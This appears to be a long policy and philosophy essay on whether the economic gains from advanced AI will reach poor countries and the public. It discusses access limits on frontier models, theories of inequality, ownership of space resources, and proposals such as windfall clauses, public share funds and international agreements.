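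Users outside the United States waited longer for the less restricted version. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had access to Mythos 5 by September (The News International, *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing*, 2026). When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that month, it limited the model to American organisations at first (tbreak, 2026). Since October, security teams have been able to apply for Mythos models through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

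For most people in poor countries, the direct loss in 2026 was small. They went without one new product for less than three weeks, as everyone else did. The precedent is more worrying. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan 2026), a DW report, adds that OpenAI also came under pressure to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A hospital that relied on such a model for diagnoses could lose it overnight in a dispute that involved neither the hospital nor its government.

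### Free services and downloadable models

Companies also give a lot of AI away. Anyone with an internet connection can use a basic version of ChatGPT for free, and in late 2025 OpenAI offered Indians a free year of a better plan. This made commercial sense, because a student who uses ChatGPT for free may pay for it later. Such giveaways don't depend on generosity, but they work best in countries where companies expect to find customers.

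The free versions are usually not the best ones. When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic included it in its paid plans. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, nearly 6% of the $4,200 average income that Latham-Proença uses for developing countries. Paying per answer can be cheaper. Developers pay $50 per million tokens of Fable 5.1 output, so a 1,000-token answer costs five cents, and one a day costs about $18 a year. A farmer could perhaps afford that, but a clinic that wanted AI agents working all day could not afford to pay by the token.

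But prices fall quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what the first Mythos model cost in April, though the company still sells the new model only to organisations it has vetted.

Downloadable models get around the vetting. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, has published its K2 models for anyone to copy. Once a university in Kampala has a copy, no company or export order can take it away. Downloadable models are therefore the closest thing in AI to generic drugs, with the advantage that copying a file costs almost nothing.

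But someone still has to run the model. The K2 models have about a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each, far more than an ordinary computer's memory can hold. The university would have to buy a very expensive server or rent one. If it rented one abroad, it would again depend on a foreign company and government. Small models that fit on a phone avoid this problem but can do less.

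Open models could also weaken the case for keeping the best systems secret. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If that happens, poor countries will gain access to very capable models, but so will the people who attack their hospitals and banks. Governments might respond by trying to stop all open releases.

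### Which barriers abundance would remove

| Barrier | Whom it kept out | Would abundance remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | African governments that could not afford even $350 a year for HIV drugs | Mostly |
| Scarcity | Poor countries waiting for vaccines in early 2021 and for lenacapavir in 2026 | Yes, if production can expand quickly |
| Patents and secrecy | HIV patients before 2001, and middle-income countries outside Gilead's licence | No |
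| Security | Organisations without access to Mythos, and users of Fable 5 for 19 days | No, and it might make this barrier higher |
| Indifference or hostility | South Africans denied treatment, and countries that received vaccines about to expire | No, though fewer people would need to care |

Abundance would help most with cost. It would also ease some of the practical problems that remain once a drug is cheap, such as the shortage of nurses, if robots and AI could do part of nurses' work. Its effect on scarcity would vary by product. Automated factories might have made enough vaccine for everyone within weeks, but computing power could stay scarce for as long as companies can profit from using more of it.

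Patents are a legal choice, and a richer world could keep them. Governments could instead pay inventors directly and let anyone make the product, and growing tax revenue would make those payments easier to afford. Growing wealth would not ease security restrictions in the same way, because a richer world would have more powerful technologies to guard. A government that limits access to an AI model because it can find software flaws would have a stronger reason to limit one that could design a virus.

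Low prices don't end indifference, but they reduce the generosity needed to supply people who cannot pay. No donor could have paid to treat everyone with HIV in Africa at $10,000 a person, but at $45 a small group of governments can pay for most of the treatment. Low prices do little for people whose own government obstructs treatment, as Mbeki's did in South Africa.

Faster progress would also make each year of delay more harmful. Treatment took about seven years to start reaching Africans in large numbers, and the drugs improved only gradually during that time. If AI compressed a century of medical progress into a decade, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible, people who waited seven years for each new treatment would be missing about seventy years' worth of progress.

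## Whether a gap matters once the poorest are rich

Suppose these barriers fall and everyone can buy what $1 million a year buys today, while a few thousand people have thousands of times as much. Scott Alexander, who expects taxes and charity to keep everyone comfortable, concedes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that a few immortal trillionaires controlling most of the cosmos "may feel weird and bad". Philosophers disagree about whether anything would be wrong with such a gap.

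### Frankfurt on having enough

Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that morality requires everyone to have enough, and that once they do, it doesn't matter if some have more. He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when only 40 units exist. All ten would die if the medicine were split equally, but eight could survive if they got five units each. He thought people who say they object to inequality are usually objecting to poverty.

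He used "enough" to mean more than survival. People have enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content with what they have, because more wouldn't fix whatever still makes them unhappy. An income of $1 million a year would meet that standard today.

In his essay on Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz reaches much the same conclusion about AI. He sees nothing inherently wrong with one person owning a galaxy while another has $1 million. If he and the people he loves were a thousand times richer and never aged, he would gladly live in a world where others owned galaxies.

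What counts as enough depends on what money can buy. Penicillin didn't exist in 1900, so nobody needed money for it. If a treatment that stops ageing costs $5 million a year in 2060, people with incomes of $1 million a year would have good reason to want more. An income floor that is generous by today's standards could therefore stop being enough as technology improves.

### Parfit on levelling down

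In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit raised a problem for anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself. They have to say that a disaster that ruined the rich and helped nobody would be an improvement in at least one respect. Blinding everyone who can see would make people more equal, and so would an explosion that destroyed the trillionaires' galaxies.

The philosopher Larry Temkin replied that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. Many people think it is bad if the wicked live better than the good, even if nobody would gain from making the wicked suffer. Someone who agrees with Temkin can regard the gap as bad in itself but still has to decide how much it matters compared with people's welfare.

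Parfit also imagined a world in which half of humanity lives twice as well as the other half, and neither half knows the other exists, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Many people find this inequality hard to object to. Owners of distant galaxies would be almost as cut off from Earth, although people on Earth would know about them.

Parfit presented a different view, on which helping people matters more the worse off they are. He compared the worse off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe even if nobody is lower down. Similarly, on this view, poor people have a stronger claim to help because their lives go badly, whether or not anyone else is rich.

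On this priority view, the gap itself isn't bad, but people still have some claim to more however rich they are. Owners should therefore share if people on $1 million a year would gain much more than the owners would lose. The strength of those people's claim depends partly on how much someone who is already rich benefits from extra money.

### How much more money is worth to a millionaire

Economists often describe the benefit *u* that a person gets from consumption *c* with this formula:

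u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

The number η measures how quickly extra money loses value. When η is 1, economists replace the formula with u = log c, which makes each doubling of consumption equally valuable. When η is 2, the formula becomes u = −1/c.

With logarithmic utility, going from $1 million to $1 billion is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $1 million, because both steps multiply consumption by 1,000. With a utility of −1/c, where c is consumption, going from $1,000 to $1 million adds 0.000999 units of utility, and going from $1 million to $1 billion adds 0.000000999, a thousandth as much. For any constant relative risk aversion η, the higher step is worth 1,000^(1 − η) times the lower one.

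| Value of η | Value of going from $1 million to $1 billion, compared with going from $1,000 to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar is worth the same) | 1,000 times as much |
| 1 (logarithmic) | The same |
| 1.26 | About a sixth |
| 1.5 | About a thirtieth |
| 2 (−1/c) | A thousandth |

Whether refusing to share is a disaster or a minor fault can depend on the choice of η. If 999 people with $1 million a year and one person with $1 billion a year shared equally, each would have about $2 million. The income of each of the 999 would double, and the billionaire's would halve about nine times. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), the net gain equals that from doubling the incomes of 990 people who live on $1,000 a year. With utility of −1/c (η = 2), the net gain is only about the same as that from doubling one such person's income.

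Latham-Proença's estimate of the harm from slow catch-up growth relies on logarithmic utility. On that assumption, ending up with $22,000 a year instead of $108,000, as people do in his central scenario, is as bad as living on $850 instead of today's $4,200. If utility is instead −1/c, where c is consumption, the first loss is about one twenty-sixth as bad as the second.

### What surveys of rich people show

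Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell estimated η at 1.26 in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), using surveys of happiness and life satisfaction from more than 50 countries. At 1.26, extra money loses its value somewhat faster than logarithmic utility implies. But few people in such surveys have incomes near $1 million a year.

Researchers have argued for years about whether extra money stops making people happier above some income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that Americans' everyday mood stopped improving above about $75,000 a year, though their rating of their lives overall kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask people about their mood at random moments, and found no plateau. *Income and Emotional Well-being* (2023), in which he and Kahneman re-examined the data with Barbara Mellers, reported a plateau only among the unhappiest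 people, at about $100,000, while everyone else's mood kept improving as income rose.

Evidence about the very rich is thinner. Grant Donnelly and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires and found that those with more than about $8 million to $10 million were only modestly happier than those with less. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth found a larger difference, with very wealthy people considerably more satisfied with their lives than people who earned over $500,000 a year.

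Even these studies can't settle the value of η for a world of millionaires, because most of them ask people to rate their lives on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes about ten doublings. If each doubling added a quarter of a point, someone who started at 8 would need a score of 10.5. Ratings near the top of the scale therefore can't show whether the benefit of each doubling has shrunk or the scale has stopped measuring it.

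Rich people today may also be satisfied partly because they have more than others, which can't be true of everyone. Having less than others seems to make people only slightly unhappier. Mowshowitz cites a review in *Nature* that found no general link between economic inequality and poor well-being or mental health. But the countries studied are far more equal than a world in which some people own galaxies.

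Another thousandfold increase in wealth probably adds less to a millionaire's comfort and luxuries than the first one did. The remaining gap therefore matters less on Parfit's priority view, unless the extra money can buy something quite different from what rich people buy now.

### Anderson and Scanlon on power and status

Elizabeth Anderson thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to how much each person has. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), she argues that the aim of equality is to end relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or look down on others. She thinks everyone should have whatever they need to take part in society as an equal citizen, but is willing to let incomes differ above that level.

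In *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), T. M. Scanlon separates several objections to inequality that people often conflate. Inequality can give some people unacceptable control over others' lives, mark people as inferior, prevent fair competition for desirable positions, and let the rich control politics. He adds that people can reasonably object to large differences in income if nobody can justify the institutions that produce them.

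On these views, the kind of wealth matters more than the amount. Someone who owned the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, couldn't use it to evict anyone on Earth. But whoever owns the AI that runs a country's hospitals, courts and police could dominate people who have $1 million a year each. Even if the owner always treated them well, they would depend on the owner's goodwill to stay comfortable.

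Control of the solar system's resources is more dangerous than control of distant galaxies. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill repeats his warning that whoever seized the solar system's unowned resources could dominate everyone else without fighting.

Mowshowitz accepts this objection. He thinks the good argument against extreme inequality is that wealth turns into power, and he tolerates the gap only if politics stays stable enough for everyone else to enjoy their money in peace. So he and Anderson could agree about the galaxies and still disagree about how likely that stability is.

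A gap could also damage people's standing even if nobody gave them orders. If a family's place depended entirely on what its ancestors owned when AI took over all work, society would resemble a hereditary aristocracy. In the discussion of Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, one commenter says that avoiding a frozen society would matter even if everyone's material needs were met. Scanlon's concern about status supports this view, and more income for the people at the bottom wouldn't remove that concern.

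### Rawls on rich and poor countries

John Rawls gave different answers for gaps between citizens of one country and gaps between countries. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that a society should allow economic inequalities only if they make its worst-off members better off than they would otherwise be. By that standard, even if the minimum income were already $1 million, the government should tax the owners more if doing so would raise it to $2 million in the long run.

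Inequality is usually defended on Rawls's principle by arguing that high rewards make talented people work harder. That argument would no longer hold under full automation. Owners might still have to keep enough money to invest, but it is hard to see how a family owning a galaxy would help the poorest citizens.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls argues that richer countries have a duty to help societies whose history or poverty prevents them from maintaining decent institutions. The duty ends when those societies can manage their own affairs justly, even if they are still much poorer than the countries that helped them.

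Rawls illustrated the limit with two countries that start out equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more rural life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy as the second. He thought it would be wrong to tax the industrial country for the other's benefit, since both were free and responsible and made their own choices.

On Rawls's view, an American with $1 million a year could still object that other Americans have billions, but a Malawian with the same income and a decent government couldn't object to American wealth, because Malawi would have passed the point at which the duty of assistance ends.

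Philosophers known as cosmopolitans think borders should matter less. Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that Rawls's domestic principle should apply worldwide, because trade and investment make the world a single system of cooperation. He also argued that nobody deserves to be born in a country with valuable natural resources.

Rawls's example fits AI badly because Malawians have not chosen to fall behind in AI in order to enjoy a slower life. Even in the example, children in the rural country are poorer because of decisions others made before they were born.

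Full automation would weaken Beitz's argument from cooperation. If rich economies no longer needed anything from poor ones, the two might hardly trade, and a theory that bases fairness on cooperation would require less sharing just when poor countries were most excluded. Beitz later dropped the idea that duties of justice depend on existing cooperation. His argument about natural resources is stronger here, because nobody made the stars, and building the first capable AI seems a poor reason to own them forever.

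### The dispute over *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes how the group thinks governments should handle advanced AI. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and put off superintelligence until 2040, and citizens receive a dividend as machines take over their jobs. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Alexander's commentary on the scenario, *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026).

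Paying $1.6 million a year to all 8 billion people would take 100 times the world's present output. Output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario, so the scenario comes close to the case in which everyone is rich.

In its epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them. Those who were rich before AGI buy up other people's galaxies, so earlier differences in wealth lead to lasting differences in who owns the cosmos. The epilogue presents this as tolerable because even the poorest people are rich by 2026 standards. Alexander explains that the group left space out of the main text because it worried that auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

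One critic of the epilogue argues that extra galaxies, unlike extra rooms in a mansion, remain valuable to someone who already has many, because living and thinking use energy and the universe has a limited supply. Someone with 1,000 galaxies has about 1,000 times as much usable energy as someone with one, and could in principle live 1,000 times as long. If an extra year of life is always worth about the same, the loss to people with less does not shrink as they get richer, which is like setting η to 0 in the table above. The critic still expects nearly all other futures to be worse than Plan A, but would prevent people from selling their shares of space.

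A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay had made a similar argument in January. If twenty people took 99% of the universe's resources for themselves, everyone else might live for 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion. The commenter compared this to rich people having soldiers take all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter. Both lifespans sound like forever today, but people who reached the end of the shorter one would feel cheated.

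The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to people alive today. The universe within reach contains roughly 20 billion times as much ordinary matter as the Milky Way. If twenty people took 99% of it, the remaining 1% would still provide a galaxy's worth of matter for every 40 people. By a rough calculation, if people could store the energy, fusing the hydrogen in a fortieth of a galaxy could supply one person with ten kilowatts, about what an American uses now, for more than 10^40 years.

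Energy would limit lifespans much sooner if people had enormous numbers of descendants or became minds that used far more power. If the population grew to fill whatever space it had, losing 99% of the resources would mostly mean that fewer people ever lived. The commenter also describes this loss, as a civilisation 1% as large as it could have been. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad when happy people who could have existed never do, so this version of the argument won't persuade everyone.

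The critic also has a more ordinary version of the lifespan argument, pointing out that people in rich countries still die because they can't afford medicine or a home. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in *The Association Between Income and Life Expectancy in the United States* (2016) that the richest 1% of American men lived 14.6 years longer than the poorest 1%. Money doesn't explain the whole gap, since illness also makes people poorer, but the gap suggests that a high average income doesn't give everyone the same chance of a long life.

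The difference could become much larger if a medical treatment could stop ageing. A man of 85 who had to wait ten years for the price to fall might die before he could afford the treatment, which would have given him centuries more life. His loss would be enormous even if he had $1 million a year and the gap closed soon afterwards. Governments could prevent this by paying for the treatment, without dividing the universe's resources equally.

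### Which values shape the future

People who care most about the very long run may have a different reason to worry about concentrated ownership. Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, by MacAskill and colleagues, distinguish humanity's chance of surviving from how good the future will be if it does. For example, if humanity had an 80% chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10% of the best possible value, the expected value would be 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while achieving the best possible future if humanity survives would raise it to 80%.

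Someone who cared only about the total value of the future would care less about who enjoys the galaxies than about what their owners do with them. They would prefer ten people who owned everything in space and filled it with free and happy societies to eight billion people who had equal shares and left it nearly empty. But nobody could be sure in advance that ten owners would behave so well, and nobody could stop them if they behaved badly.

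Christiano writes in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. He thinks AI may change this, so that the distribution soon after human-level AI arrives has very long-lasting consequences. According to MacAskill, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so decisions about who gets them could affect nearly the whole future.

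Dividing control among more owners doesn't by itself make their values better. Suppose each owner has a 1% chance of being cruel. If one person owns the universe, there is a 1% chance that cruelty affects all of it. If 1,000 people own equal parts, some cruelty is almost certain, but it affects about 1% of the universe. The expected amount of cruelty is the same, but dividing control makes it very unlikely that cruelty affects the whole universe.

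The stronger argument for dividing control is that people can trade. The *Better Futures* essays suggest that people with different values could often make deals that satisfy all of them. Someone who mainly wanted a comfortable life on Earth might sell a distant galaxy cheaply to someone who wanted to fill it with flourishing societies. If 1% of people had such ambitions, they could shape far more than 1% of space. If there were only ten owners at the start, there might be nobody with those ambitions among them.

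Letting people sell their claims to galaxies, as they do in the *AI 2040* epilogue, is partly defensible because sales could improve how people use space even if they made ownership very unequal. But the market would favour whoever wanted galaxies most, and some of those buyers might want worshippers or monuments to themselves.

Long distances would make deals hard to enforce. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) gives the example of Earl on Earth, who spends resources on something that Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, in return for a similar favour. If Andy cheated, Earl would not find out for more than two million years. If the ruler of a distant star created vast suffering, outsiders might learn of it too late or be unable to intervene.

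The post develops a suggestion from the *AI 2040* space supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard, more powerful than anything the colonists could build. The guards would protect property, enforce agreements, and prevent colonists from causing vast suffering or destroying the universe. They would otherwise leave the colonists to govern themselves.

Such guards could limit how much harm owners with bad values do, but they could also make inequality harder to undo. Past societies have reversed extreme concentrations of property through revolutions and confiscation, and a guard that protected property perfectly would rule out both. Forethought acknowledges that the plan would lock in whatever rules the guards enforced. The plan would let legitimate authorities update the rules, perhaps by popular vote, and possibly let the guards collect taxes. Whether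 the gap became permanent would then depend on who counted as a legitimate authority and whether those authorities could tax the owners.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) expresses more confidence that ordinary liberal institutions can handle such problems. It compares longtermists to Karl Marx, who saw that industrial capitalism could push wages down and concentrate wealth and power, but wrongly expected a crisis that only a new economic system could solve. Wages are now far higher than in his time, inequality is lower, and more people share political power. LawAI credits these changes to property rights, freedom of contract and democratic government.

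This is a good reason not to give up liberal institutions for an untested plan to perfect the universe. But Marx's forecast failed at a time when factories and armies still depended on ordinary people. In a world of millionaires who don't work, the same institutions would have to protect people who had money and legal rights but whose work nobody needed.

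## Whether sharing must be agreed before the gains arrive

Britain had factories for more than a century before it had a modern welfare state. Governments reduced industrial inequality long after it appeared, and people who regard inequality from AI as an ordinary distributional problem expect them to do so again. If governments can still tax AI fortunes in 2060, it matters little whether anyone agreed on the tax in 2030. But if by then the owners can escape taxes and ignore voters, other people have to secure their share beforehand.

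The New York politician Alex Bores thinks it will be too late to set policy once mass job losses and concentrated wealth arrive, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026).

### The bargain under uncertainty

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rivals should make deals while nobody knows who will win. Suppose five rivals are equally likely to build superintelligence first, and the winner will control everything. They could all promise now to split everything equally, whoever wins. Each rival would then have a guaranteed 20% instead of a 20% chance of everything.

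Both are worth 20% on average, but most people would value the first fifth of the world's resources more than the last. Suppose the benefit of a share is its square root:

Guaranteed fifth: √0.2 = 0.447

One-in-five chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

The guarantee is worth more than twice as much. Even a guaranteed 5%, worth 0.224, would beat the gamble.

Once the race is over, the winner has everything, worth 1. Keeping its promise to share would reduce that to 0.447 and bring it nothing in return, because it no longer risks losing. Similarly, a homeowner who gets through the year without a fire has no selfish reason to pay for that year's insurance afterward.

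Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) apply similar reasoning to power in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling their own lives than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

But the bargain protects only those who might win. Malawi has almost no chance of building superintelligence first, so no rival needs to offer it anything. Bostrom and colleagues argue that it is only fair to include such countries. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would be exposed to the risk of an AI disaster, so she should get some of the benefits if things go well. The leading powers could ignore that argument without losing anything.

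### Overconfidence, broken promises and unknown stakes

Rivals who overrate their chances may refuse a fair deal. Under the square-root formula, a chance *p* of winning everything is worth as much as a guaranteed share of *p*². If two countries each think they have a 70% chance of winning, each will accept 49%, so they can still split the total equally. If each thinks it has a 75% chance, each will demand at least 56%, and no deal is possible. If leaders valued every additional galaxy equally, any overconfidence would rule out a deal.

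A promise to share can be worth making even if it isn't completely reliable. In the five-way race, a rival that intends to keep its promise gains from the deal if it expects the others to keep theirs at least 31% of the time. But a rival that plans to cheat gains even more by signing, so a signature is weak evidence of who would honour the deal. After the race, no court could force a winner with overwhelming military power to hand over four-fifths of what it had won.

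The parties also don't know what they would be dividing. A fifth of AI companies' profits might be worth little if competition kept profits low and most of the wealth went to landowners or chipmakers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that existing agreements may weaken when change is very fast. A government that wanted to abandon a ten-year-old treaty could argue, perhaps correctly, that the world had changed beyond recognition.

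### What companies and their founders have promised

Companies are easier to hold to a promise than superpowers because they have to obey courts. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of their profits if those profits reach a substantial fraction of world output.

Suppose a company signed a pledge to donate half of its profits above 1% of world output. At today's output, it would owe nothing on the first $1.28 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. On a profit of $2 trillion, it would owe $360 billion. A company that thinks such profits unlikely gives up little by signing, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American corporate law allows it to sign.

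The threshold is a weak point because ten companies that each earned 0.9% of world output would together earn 9% and owe nothing. A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to get the terms changed.

OpenAI changed its own terms long before any such windfall. It began as a nonprofit and set up a profit-making arm in March 2019. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment grew to $10 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $9 billion.

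The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's cap on investors' returns would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap and give investors ordinary shares. It said the cap had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received about 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation probably gains from the change if OpenAI is moderately successful, because under the cap it would have received little until investors had taken their full returns.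 But it gave up its claim to most of the money if OpenAI is extremely successful, which is the case OpenAI created the cap for.

All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, a larger promise than the 10% that Alexander attributed to Amodei. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei's worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the pledge at $112 billion, based on the price of Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026. Divided among 8 billion people, that would be a single payment of $14 each.

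Anthropic's founders could still change their minds. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, notes that the company describes their pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have signed the Giving Pledge, which also isn't legally binding, and in which billionaires promise to give away at least half of their wealth.

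Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a fund for public benefit. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value. If these rises compound, a tenfold increase would let the board raise the fund's stake to 15%. This is firmer than a pledge because the shares are already in the fund. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund, and the board does not have to add more shares.

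### Giving the public shares

If the public owned shares from the start, people wouldn't have to rely on later donations. Anthropic listed national funds with stakes in AI companies among its policy ideas in 2025, and American politicians took up the idea in 2026. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies the government might take stakes in.

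Quartz (2026) describes a plan from Altman and his colleagues in which each major American AI company would give 5% of its shares to a fund like Alaska's. Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax of half their shares on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. According to Fortune, Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American $1,000 a year.

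That payment is calculated as if the companies distributed 5% of their value each year. Most technology companies distribute far less, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payment. On the same assumptions, Altman's 5% would pay each American about $100 a year.

Public ownership could also make governments worse regulators, a conflict Abdullahi (2026) raises in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A government that owned half of a company would lose money whenever it delayed one of the company's dangerous models. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. In *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*, Scott Stanford instead complains that all these plans leave the shares with the government.

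They also leave out foreigners. The bill that Sanders's office drafted justifies the tax by saying that AI gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", but only Americans would receive the payments. If the fund shared the same $350 billion a year with everyone in the world, each person would get $44. If the companies then became a hundred times as valuable, that would rise to $4,400 a year, slightly more than today's average income in developing countries other than China.

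Bostrom (2025) proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that companies develop AGI under a host government's safety rules and that people, funds and governments anywhere be able to buy shares in them, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or single them out for punitive taxes. The companies could put data centres in several countries, and those countries could seize the data centres if the host broke its promise. Bostrom hopes that rivals who owned part of the leading company would have less reason to race against it.

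He compares this with a project that the American government owns. Even if every American had an equal stake, 4.2% of the world's people would own all of it, and the Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. His plan would therefore spread ownership somewhat more widely, but it would give nothing to Americans with no savings, who would own part of the national project.

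Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence. Anthropic's shares first sold for $83 each, about a week's income for someone on $4,200 a year. He suggests governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor. But the promise not to impose punitive taxes might also stop the host government from later taxing shareholders heavily enough to support everyone without shares.

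### Agreements between governments

A global progressive tax on capital, which Trammell and Patel recommend, wouldn't require poor people to buy anything. But owners could move their money to a country that refused to join. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, and the investor sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after around a decade. At 100%, this would take less than a year. Robot factories wouldn't need local workers, so investors could build them almost anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

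Other countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens have small economies. A haven that attracted much of the world's robot-building could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. Countries would therefore need to agree on the tax and how to enforce it before any haven became that large.

Governments have shared control of a valuable technology before. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to run a worldwide satellite network. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) proposes it as one model for building AGI. Members invested money and received returns, satellite services and access to the technology. They had votes in proportion to their use of the network, which gave the United States 60.1% at first. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States also needed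 the support of other members with 12.5% of the votes.

The founders reached a deal quickly by making it temporary. The United States got favourable terms but promised to renegotiate them later. It did, and the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped its share of the votes at 40%.

Intelsat is encouraging evidence that a leading country will keep a promise to give up some control. But the United States wanted allies in the Cold War and needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them. A country with superintelligence might not need such help. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and competitors had appeared. Its pricing rules had given developing countries much lower prices than they would otherwise have paid, but by then rich members no longer had much reason to support Intelsat.

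### Shares of space that people can't sell

The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue would give everyone a share of space resources and forbid them to sell it, lease it for thousands of years or borrow against it. The epilogue lets people sell their shares, which the critic compares to Russia's privatisation of state companies in the 1990s.

From October 1992, Russia gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares. Prices rose more than twentyfold that year, and many people sold their vouchers for a few dollars or put them into investment funds that later collapsed. By the end of the decade, a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry.

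The sale of vouchers was only part of the cause. Managers and workers could buy shares in their own companies on favourable terms, and managers often ended up in control. In 1995 the state also began handing stakes in some of its most valuable oil and metal companies to well-connected bankers through rigged auctions, which a ban on selling vouchers wouldn't have prevented.

Many Russians had to sell their privatization vouchers to buy food. People with $1 million a year wouldn't need to sell a galaxy for that reason, but they might still sell it far too cheaply, because nobody knows what a galaxy is worth. A ban on sales would protect them, but it would also stop useful trades between people with different plans for space.

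Governments could instead distribute space gradually. The space supplement to *AI 2040* mentions handing out 10% of resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. The critic would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and let later generations assign each more distant shell. If probes can eventually travel 16 billion light years, the first allocation would cover less than a billionth of a billionth of the reachable volume.

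Later rounds could reward people for having as many children or making as many copies of themselves as they can. Owners of the nearest stars could also send probes outwards before anyone had assigned the next shell. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, which might prevent such early launches. Governments may find that rule easier to accept now, while no country can send such a mission.

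### The case for waiting

Rules written now could turn out badly. Under Sanders's bill, a company with $199 million in sales could lose half its shares by selling slightly more, so it might stay small or move abroad. OpenAI says it designed its profit cap for a race with one likely winner, but the race turned out differently. Bostrom and colleagues warn that governments may rush through ill-conceived regulation during a rapid transition.

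Richer societies may also be more willing to share, because helping everyone would take a much smaller part of their output. Trammell and Patel add that people tend to regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages. Voters who no longer hoped to get rich by working might object less to taxing the rich.

Foreign aid gives reason to doubt that rich countries will share more later, since donors haven't given a larger share of their income as they have grown richer. Waiting could still be worth the risk if later rules were much better. Suppose a rule made today would certainly give the people left out 1% of world output, and a better rule made later would give them 5%. By the square-root formula, they should wait only if the chance of getting the later rule is above 45%. Norwegians might reasonably expect their government to keep sharing AI wealth with them.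 Malawians would be relying on foreign governments they can't vote out, so they have more reason to want an agreement now.

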